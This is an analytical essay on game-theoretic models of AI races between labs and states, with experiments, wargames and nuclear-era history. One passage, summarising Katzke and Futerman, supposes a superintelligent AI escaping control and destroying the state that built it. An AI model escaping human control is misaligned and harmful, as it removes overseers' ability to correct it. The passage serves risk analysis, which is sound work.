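The model's main results still hold in an extension where a disaster harms only the state that caused it. Competition for the prize can therefore push states into dangerous shortcuts even when they would bear all the harm themselves.

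### When safer technology tempts states to take more risk

Drivers sometimes go faster when their cars have better brakes. Economists call this risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues found that in a race between states, it can more than cancel an improvement in safety.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead of the other. If each deployment of a state's most capable AI has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster, both states deploy as soon as they can. Above about 20%, they can settle into a more cautious pattern, where both wait while one is ahead and deploy a less capable AI if they draw level.

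The chance that the race ends in disaster can be calculated from the example's settings, assuming the states settle into the safest pattern available. It is about 4% when each deployment carries a 22% risk. If researchers lower that risk to 16%, the chance of disaster rises to about 17%, because both states stop waiting. Further safety improvements reduce the chance again, since the states are already deploying at every opportunity.

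Making dangerous versions of AI safer can tempt rivals to deploy them, but how strongly depends on how hostile the rivals are to each other. Bitter rivals deploy these versions anyway, so making them safer is more likely to help. If moving control of AI from firms to states increased hostility, safety research would help more often, although the race would be more dangerous to begin with.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a milder form of risk compensation among firms. In his model, three AI labs race with 5% of their computing power devoted to safety and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three raise that share to 25%, they also shift computing power from serving customers to making their systems more capable, and the risk falls to 54%. With the same effort on safety, a common rule that also set their speed would reduce the risk to 4%. In Gan's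 model, audits like those six American companies accepted in the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence could therefore reduce the danger but would not slow the race.

### How fast the racers go

Gan's model covers both safety and the pace of development, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. Slower development gives safety research time to catch up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

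In Gan's analysis, racing labs get through the period in 18 months. A common pace set in their joint interest would extend that to 69 months and reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. That pace accounts only for losses to the labs themselves, and including harm to the public would presumably justify even more caution.

He explains the difference by asking how much safer an extra month of delay would have to make the labs before they accepted it. With *N* labs, the answer for a racing lab is

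*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a common rule it is only *r*, or 0.25% a month. For three racing labs it is 8.3% a month, made up of 0.25% for impatience, 0.5% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest for the prize.

How much of the risk comes from the contest depends on which of the two pressures is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, and making each lab count all the danger from its own research then cuts it to 6%. In that order, the contest accounts for 91% of the drop. If the labs count all the danger first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, so the contest accounts for only 39% of the drop. The order matters because the two pressures reinforce each other.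 A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs a safety gain three times as large to make up for giving away the same advantage.

| Contest's share of the difference in risk | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

These percentages also depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The three labs, the 18 months and the 75% risk are judgements rather than measurements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of the industry's value and that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research. He then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend that much, which means that any of this spending not explained by impatience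 or the hazard externality was attributed to the contest.

If racing carried a risk below about 12%, those two pressures alone would push the labs past the assumed speed, and the contest would explain none of it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not cover a full-speed race, for which an estimate should be higher. Still, they show that the contest's large share is far from certain.

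Gan models labs and treats restraint between countries in a separate paper, but his formula leads to much the same trade-off as the earlier example of five firms and two states. With two racers instead of three, the safety gain needed to justify a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 5.0%. The period lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53%. But if a head start mattered about 1.7 times as much to states as to firms, the two states would race as hard as the three labs, and if it mattered more, they would race harder.

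In this model, one racer cannot reduce the risk much alone. If a single lab slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. Publishing every discovery immediately would slow all the labs to the same pace as the rule, since none could get ahead and each lab's research would advance the whole industry. But publishing discoveries reveals much more than telling rivals how capable one is, and two hostile states would find it harder to accept than firms would.

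Gan's labs choose one level of effort and keep to it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let racers change their decisions during the race. In their model, two equally advanced firms may pause while their systems are only slightly ahead of safety research, but race once the gap is larger. If governments took over from the firms, the timing could therefore matter as well as the number of governments.

### Fewer racers with more to spend

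*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, gives another reason to expect a race with fewer competitors to be safer. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

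When enough firms compete to build AGI, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A state that expected its rival to build AGI anyway could reason the same way, however much it feared the result.

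In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger changes once the number of firms passes a threshold. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers have enough to invest in both safety and speed. National projects would probably be few and well funded, so this part of the model supports government control, provided that states are no more eager to win than firms were.

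According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that in some circumstances, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to slow down too. The government would have to convince its competitors that it would go slowly, which would be harder if it had started the project mainly to beat another country.

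## Does fear of a shared catastrophe restrain rival states?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each avoided attacking the other partly because they expected devastating retaliation. Some people hope that fear of an AI catastrophe will restrain governments in the same way. Others think a state will race however much it fears the result, because its rival could cause the same catastrophe even if the state held back. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published several models of this choice, usually with the United States and China in mind, and reached very different conclusions.

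### When both sides can hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe a game in which two countries simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. The first to get AGI receives a benefit *A* and the other a benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the risk of losing control, of misuse and of war between great powers.

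When the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, the expected benefit rises by 20. The table shows one country's payoff with these values for a low cost and a high one.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
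| Accelerates | Holds back | 70 | 50 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When the loss *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 30, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so it is a trust game. Restraint becomes stable once *c* exceeds the 20 that a country gains by accelerating alone.

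But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is worth 20 more than holding back in both columns, because the rival has already imposed the cost on everyone. Two countries that each expect the other to accelerate would therefore race even if *c* were a million. In this game, fear of a catastrophe can make restraint worthwhile for a state that trusts its rival, but it doesn't give the state a reason for that trust.

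Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If one government put the loss at 10 and the other at 30, the less worried government would accelerate whatever the other did, and the other, knowing this, would accelerate too.

### A race that neither side wants

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They borrow their assumptions from people who want the United States to race. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend the assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

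- An AI that could overcome a nuclear deterrent would give rivals a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before anyone finished it. They might not attack if they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be close and victory uncertain.
- An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if it escaped control. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved very quickly, which is also when control would be hardest.
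- Whoever controlled the AI could overpower courts, legislatures and political opponents at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that neither build artificial superintelligence. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

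A state can tolerate that much doubt only because the payoff for racing alone is as low as 2. If it were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. The payoff might well be higher for some leaders than for their countries, since a president or party secretary who expected to control the AI could see the concentration of power as a benefit.

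Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government that cares only about survival still builds superintelligence. The United States believes that if it builds the system, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese domination. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%. Making both outcomes twice as bad would not change the decision, because it depends entirely on what the United States expects China to do.

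### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a more pessimistic argument. Two states are close to having AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. A working AGI is worth *V*, and the state that comes second receives a share *S* of that value. The AGI stays under control with probability *π*. If it doesn't, each state loses *D*. The leader also pays a cost *I* to deploy. The expected payoffs are:

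Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both lines contain the same expected loss from a catastrophe. Subtracting one from the other leaves (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*, so *D* has no effect on whether a state would rather lead or follow. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose *V* is 100, *π* is 85%, *D* is 1,000, *I* is 10 and the follower gets nothing. The leader can expect to lose 75 and the follower 150, so each state would rather lead, even though deployment leaves both worse off. If *D* rises to 10,000, the expected losses rise to 1,425 and 1,500, but the leader still loses 75 less than the follower.

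Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AGI values at which a state deploys despite expecting a loss. In the example, a state would rather lead than follow once AGI is worth about 12, but it expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 188. When *D* is 10,000, the upper limit rises to about 1,776. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which states race against their own interests.

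Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's model because a state that doesn't attack can usually expect to survive. The destruction that would follow an attack is a reason only against attacking, so greater destruction deters more strongly. In Tan's model, a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's accident.

Tan leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. If neither did, both would get zero in the example, which is better than losing 75. He justifies the omission by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead. Abraham and colleagues instead model the choice before the race begins, but in their game, too, the harm from a shared catastrophe no longer affects a state's decision once the rival accelerates. They and Tan disagree mainly about whether governments should treat the rival's decision as settled.

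Another problem is that Tan compares leading and following at the same moment, although in his model continued safety research makes a catastrophe less likely. By his formula, if the risk of catastrophe were 15% after five years of research, a sixth year would reduce it to about 10%. A state whose restraint delayed the first deployment by a year would therefore face less risk as a follower than as a leader, and *D* would no longer cancel out.

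A government that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry. If it expects a 10% chance of catastrophe from its own system and 15% from its rival's, and the harm from a catastrophe, *D*, is 1,000, then the benefit of going first rises by 50. A larger *D* would raise it more. Both governments can believe their own AI would be safer, although at most one can be right.

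Tan therefore doubts that a serious but survivable AI accident would slow the race, unless it led governments to change the rewards. He proposes that the leader deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the loss that a catastrophe would cause each state, which he admits no state could afford. There is also no authority above states to collect it. He also proposes sharing the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 48% of AGI's value.

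### What one state's restraint changes

The disagreement comes down to a short calculation. Let winning be worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. If a state races, it is sure to win, with a chance *p* of catastrophe. If it holds back, its rival wins, with a chance *q* of catastrophe. Racing is worth (1 − *p*) − *pC*, and holding back is worth −*qC*, so racing pays if:

1 − *p* > (*p* − *q*)*C*

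With *p* at 15%, the answer depends on *q*.

| Chance of catastrophe if the state holds back (*q*) | Racing stops paying once *C* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 |
| 5% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 15% | No limit: racing always pays |
| 20% | No limit: a larger *C* makes racing more attractive |

Tan's main result corresponds to the row where *q* is also 15%. The bottom row describes a government that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. In the rows above those two, the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe does deter racing.

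Restraint by one state could lower the total danger. In Gan's model, the risk fell from 75% to 57% when one of three AI labs slowed down. If *p* and *q* took those values, racing would stop being worthwhile once *C* exceeded about 1.4. But a rival government might keep going at full speed because it didn't believe the other side had slowed, or because its own generals and companies were pushing it to. Nobody has measured how a government would respond, and the responses in the models are assumptions.

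The calculation also changes if the rival holds back. Suppose that if both hold back, each has an even chance of winning later without any danger, which is worth 0.5. Racing while the rival holds back is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so holding back is better once *C* exceeds 2.3. With *q* at 5%, a state whose *C* lies between 2.3 and 8.5 is in a trust game, because it holds back if its rival does and races if its rival races. With *q* at 15%, the same is true for any *C* above 2.3, so each state races if it expects the other to, however terrible the catastrophe.

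Governments may have a larger *C* than firms. In the earlier example of low enmity between states, the firm would lose 80 by coming second and another 20 in a disaster, so its *C* is 0.25. The country would lose 150 by coming second and another 850 in a disaster, so its *C* is 5.7. On the figures above, the firm would race even if its rival stopped, while the country would stop if its rival did. Moving custody from firms to governments could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, where reassurance might work. But the figures are invented, and a government that feared defeat as much as destruction, as the United States does in Katzke and Futerman's example, would have a *C* of zero.

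### When one state is ahead

In the calculation, a state that races is certain to win, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for luck and for a difference in capability. In their model, each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. They set the chance of catastrophe at 15% if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and at zero if a pausing state wins.

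A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability, because precautions slow development. When luck plays a small part and the two states are otherwise equally capable, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time.

Their formulas give the following ranges of *C* when the winner takes everything. A lead of 0.2 is slightly more than a rival could make up by racing.

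| Stable outcome | Two level states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| The leader pauses and the weaker state races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes preemption, subversion, trust and safe harmony. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the stronger side has more room for caution. The weaker state keeps racing until a catastrophe would be about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. Above that ratio, a state with a clear lead can start a joint pause without any promise from its rival. Two evenly matched states might need an agreement at any value of *C* up to 8.9.

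The ranges also depend on the other assumptions. If the loser kept 30% of the value of victory, two evenly matched states would both pause once *C* exceeded 5.9. If luck played a larger part, they would both pause once *C* exceeded 2.2, because racing would give a smaller advantage.

The result depends heavily on what a pause means. In this model, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and would build it safely, so pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. This kind of pause seems closer to careful development than to a moratorium. A state that stopped development entirely would have no chance of winning if its rival kept going, and the danger would stay at 15%. As in Tan's model, no value of *C* would then make it worthwhile for a state to stop alone.

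Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summits that began in 2023 and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows rising concern, but not how governments would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

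### Races that last for years

Governments would probably revise their decisions many times before anyone built AGI, so Abraham and colleagues extend their game over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI, and these returns can differ between the two strategies.

In the earlier example with a cost of 10, a country gained 10 by accelerating alone. Suppose each country must commit to one strategy, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Restraint is then stable if it earns a country at least 1.1 more per year than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50% a year, restraint must earn at least 10 more, so holding back becomes harder as AGI seems nearer.

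Restraint might not earn a country more in the meantime. A country that accelerates may waste money on rushed projects, but it may also have better products to sell. If accelerating earned more than restraint every year, a longer race would give a country more reason to accelerate.

When countries can respond to each other's choices, each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks an agreement. This threat works if each country can detect a breach by the other, if mutual restraint leaves both better off than mutual acceleration until AGI arrives, and if AGI is far enough away for the punishment to matter. A state that expected to build AGI within months might ignore the threat, because the race would end before the punishment had much effect.

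Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, reaches bleaker results. In the basic version of Root's game, the economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each chooses to sabotage the other. Root then adds powerful new AGI-enabled weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition strengthens the incentives to compete. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to more countries.

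Repeated dealings can therefore support cooperation in one model and undermine it in another. Sabotage also complicates the case for government control. Firms can steal secrets or hire away staff, but they can't launch military strikes as states can. A state that can disrupt a rival's project may be able to avoid losing without racing as hard, but an attack on a foreign data centre could start a war.

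### How people behave when the loss is shared

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict, although the stakes are much smaller. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. Each group had to pay a total of €120 into a common account over ten rounds. If it fell short, every member risked losing whatever they had left. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. Greater danger produced more restraint, but half the groups still fell short at a 90% risk.

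Governments also don't know how far they can take AI before the danger becomes serious. *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty on 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each player. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could announce targets and make pledges beforehand, but they didn't have to keep them.

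Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips, but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, did about as well as groups that knew both figures.

The prices explain why the threshold matters so much. If a pool needs exactly one more chip, the player who buys it pays at most €1 and saves €15. Each player therefore has a reason to contribute as long as the others do, as in a trust game. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above the first 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also pays each player €0.05. The buyer therefore gains only €0.20 from a chip that costs up to €1,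 although the ten players together gain €2. Players who have used up their cheap chips are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was small and almost always failed when it was large, with a sharp change in between. At the prices in the first experiment, a €1 chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

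Nobody knows which AI capability would make a system impossible to control, or how close current systems are to it. Each government can tell itself that the next step is probably safe and that its own caution would make little difference. If the experiments are a guide, research that identifies that capability and how close it is could do more to restrain governments than warnings about how bad a catastrophe would be. Tan's model also suggests that such warnings would have little effect, though for a different reason.

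In these experiments, each player's choices affected everyone's risk of catastrophe, but no player gained by moving ahead of the others or had to fear domination by a rival. Two governments in an AI race would face both pressures, so the experiments may make cooperation look too easy. But two governments might coordinate more easily than ten students, and they would have far more to lose than the €15 at stake in the experiments.

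In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2021) studied rivalry without a shared danger. Two players earned money over several rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons could pay to strike the other, which wiped out almost all of the victim's future earnings and ended their ability to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Players were also more cautious about attacking when they couldn't see how many weapons the other had. Trade that benefited both players made attacks less likely but did not necessarily prevent an expensive arms build-up.

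The finding about secrecy applies to a decision to attack an existing opponent. A player who doesn't know the other's strength may be afraid to strike, whereas a government that doesn't know its rival's progress in AI may speed up in case it is behind. The strike in the experiment also harmed only its victim, so we can't tell from the results whether a disaster that harmed both players would have made them more careful.

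### Wargames about AI

Intelligence Rising is a simulation game that combines rivalry with the danger of a catastrophe. Players form teams, typically four, that represent large technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. The teams compete for researchers, computing power and data while new AI capabilities appear. The developers' 2024 account of the game, based on 43 sessions over four years, predates today's most capable AI systems.

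According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers found that the technology firms generally ended up racing. The firms emphasised safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI, and the developers had grown more concerned about this over time. Disruptions to the supply of computer chips slowed progress but did not stop it, and the situation became less stable.

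The games suggest that people who know about the danger of a catastrophe may still race, and that governments can respond violently to a rival's lead. However, the games are weak evidence about real governments. The developers designed the game partly to teach players about the dangers of an AI race, so its rules may encourage one. They also relied on the observations of the people who ran the sessions, and had no comparison group that played without a catastrophe. Most importantly, players face no real harm if they lose a simulated war.

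RAND has since run a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Participants play the senior officials on the US National Security Council's Principals Committee and must recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. The format is better suited to studying how one government might decide than whether two rival governments would both hold back.

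## How did governments handle dangerous technologies in earlier rivalries?

Unlike players in a wargame, the people who ran nuclear and biological weapons programmes faced real danger. They had to decide how much risk to accept while believing, rightly or wrongly, that an enemy might be ahead. Some of their decisions were reckless. Rivalry may explain why, but governments have also neglected safety and hidden accidents in projects that had no foreign competitor, so it helps to compare each case with what governments did when they were not racing.

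### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, American physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller studied whether an atomic bomb could set off a larger explosion in hydrogen fuel. Teller noticed that a bomb would produce temperatures that had never occurred on Earth. The heat might cause nuclear reactions in the surrounding air or water, and if these released enough energy to heat the next layer, the reactions would spread around the world. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Oppenheimer informed his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In the race models, this preference corresponds to an enmity below 1, meaning that he considered a disaster worse than the enemy's victory.

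The physicists immediately did more calculations. The fire could spread only if the reactions released energy faster than the hot air lost it, mainly through radiation from electrons. Even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react, the losses were larger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report by three of the project's scientists, which found a self-spreading reaction unlikely "whatever the temperature". The margin of safety shrank as the air got hotter, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could heat enough air to matter. The scientists still called for further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, although the United States had already exploded its first three atomic bombs in 1945.

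Accounts differ on how small a risk Compton would accept. The figures come from an interview he gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. The magazine Nautilus reports that he set a limit of three in a million, while Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* puts the odds he approved at slightly less than one in three million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths, about 400 of them American. At one in three million, the total is below 800. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, told Horgan it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Perhaps nobody applied a numerical limit at the time.

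Ord praises the scientists for taking the danger seriously but doubts that their check was good enough. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and their country stood to gain from the bomb, which could have biased them. Ord compares the calculation with one for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos expected an explosion equivalent to 5 million tonnes of TNT, having assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other form, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted. A limit of three in a million means little if there is even a 1% chance of a serious mistake in the calculation behind it.

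Fear of Germany explains the project's secrecy, but not the lack of a second opinion. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a separate team of its own scientists to analyse the problem, and another to make the strongest case against going ahead. The project could have done both without revealing anything to the Germans. This part of the risk therefore came from weak oversight, which the government could have improved without leaving the race.

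If Teller had been right, a German bomb could have destroyed the world as easily as an American one. The Germans also worried about a runaway reaction. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether nuclear fission would stay under control. Hitler disliked the thought of ruling a burning planet, but he sometimes joked about it and said he would not live to see it.

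### After the German threat had gone

Ord considers fear of a German bomb a reasonable motive for the American project, although signs of American work sped up the German programme slightly. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left the project because of this news, but almost everyone else stayed. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany's surrender.

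The war against Japan gave the Manhattan Project another purpose, and some officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The money already spent also made the project hard to stop. According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million on it in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected Congress to ask what the money had bought. These motives applied even without a rival who might get the bomb first. The Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff when it reached a moderate scale in 1943.

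Secrecy kept objections out of public debate. In June 1945, scientists in Chicago warned in the Franck Report that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would encourage an arms race. According to the physics magazine CERN Courier, the report was top secret for years, and Compton and Oppenheimer advised the government to use the bombs immediately. The physicist Niels Bohr had proposed making the Soviet Union a partner to avoid an arms race, but Winston Churchill blocked the plan. Ord thinks the plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies had already obtained the main secrets.

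Scientists outside government had also failed to keep dangerous knowledge from rivals. In early 1939, Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish findings about nuclear chain reactions. Competition for the discovery weakened restraint, as competition between states did, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway in March and April. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and started a project.

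### Fallout at home and abroad

Governments conducted an estimated 2,069 nuclear tests between 1945 and 2017, according to *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen, Østern and colleagues, 2025), a study for the aid and campaign group Norwegian People's Aid. About a quarter took place above ground, in space or at sea. These tests accounted for more than 80% of the total explosive power and spread radioactive fallout around the world.

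Estimates of the deaths vary widely. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), working with the National Cancer Institute on an official estimate, expected about 11,000 extra cancer deaths among people who lived in the United States at any time between 1951 and 2000. That figure covers only radiation from outside the body, and the researchers called their dose estimates crude. Their report also cites a separate estimate that radioactive iodine from the Nevada test site would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, most of them not fatal.

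In an early working paper, the economist Meyers (2017) estimated that fallout from Nevada contributed to between 330,000 and 441,000 deaths in the United States from 1951 to 1973. That is 30 to 40 times the official figure, but his estimate was not limited to cancers from external radiation.

Casey-Maslen and colleagues expect atmospheric nuclear tests to cause at least two million cancer deaths worldwide, a quarter of which have already happened, and a similar number of deaths from heart disease and strokes. They consider this a low estimate. But the estimate adds up tiny risks to billions of people, so it depends heavily on how much harm very small doses do. The study also describes a statistical analysis in which Körblein attributed about 1.1 million infant deaths in the United States and five European countries to fallout. Körblein urged caution because changes in medicine and living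 conditions can also affect infant mortality.

Ending the Nevada tests would not have been enough to protect Americans from fallout. According to CDC figures, about 58% of the average American's external dose came from tests outside Nevada, including American tests in the Pacific and other countries' tests. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) concludes that tests outside Nevada caused most of the 11,000 deaths. Each nuclear power was therefore harming its own people as well as its rivals', and no country could prevent all of the harm alone.

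People near the test sites received the heaviest radiation doses. Makhijani (2025), in *Legacy of US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands*, counts 67 American tests there between 1946 and 1958. Their combined yield was 108.5 megatons, more than a hundred times that of all the atmospheric tests in Nevada. In February 1946, the month after the US government decided to test at Bikini Atoll, an American officer asked the people living there to leave "for the welfare of all men".

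American officials knew early on that fallout could spread far. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) estimated how many atomic bombs would cause such widespread contamination. Another Los Alamos report by Reines, *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, judged the feasibility of tests by their possible effect on "American lives, well-being, and property". That standard gave the government a reason to hold its largest tests far from the United States.

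The Soviet Union and China tested nuclear weapons within their own borders, the Soviet Union mainly in Kazakhstan and the Arctic, and China in its western deserts. France tested in Algeria and Polynesia, and Britain tested in Australia and on Pacific islands that now belong to Kiribati. Many of the people living near the test sites had little political influence, whether or not they were citizens. A state may therefore discount the losses of some of its own people as well as those of foreigners.

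Rivalry explains why governments wanted to test nuclear weapons better than it explains how they treated the victims. In 2013, only after a long court battle, France released thousands of pages about its tests in Polynesia, which revealed that fallout had reached islanders without their knowledge. Casey-Maslen and colleagues report that British and American studies of the tests' effects in Kiribati are still secret. A foreign power would learn little about building a bomb from villagers' medical records, so governments probably had other reasons to hide them, such as avoiding embarrassment and claims for compensation.

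### Stopping the tests

Castle Bravo contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Public protest grew as scientists found radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth. In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused testing while they negotiated a ban. No treaty required the pause, but it lasted almost three years.

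The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on nuclear testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The next month, it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest in history, which accounted for about a ninth of the power of all atmospheric tests. Even so, as a precaution, its designers had replaced some of the bomb's uranium with lead, which halved its power and greatly reduced the fallout. In 1962, the nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, more than in any other year.

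In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty allowed underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections. Aircraft could collect debris from an open-air test far from the site, but instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

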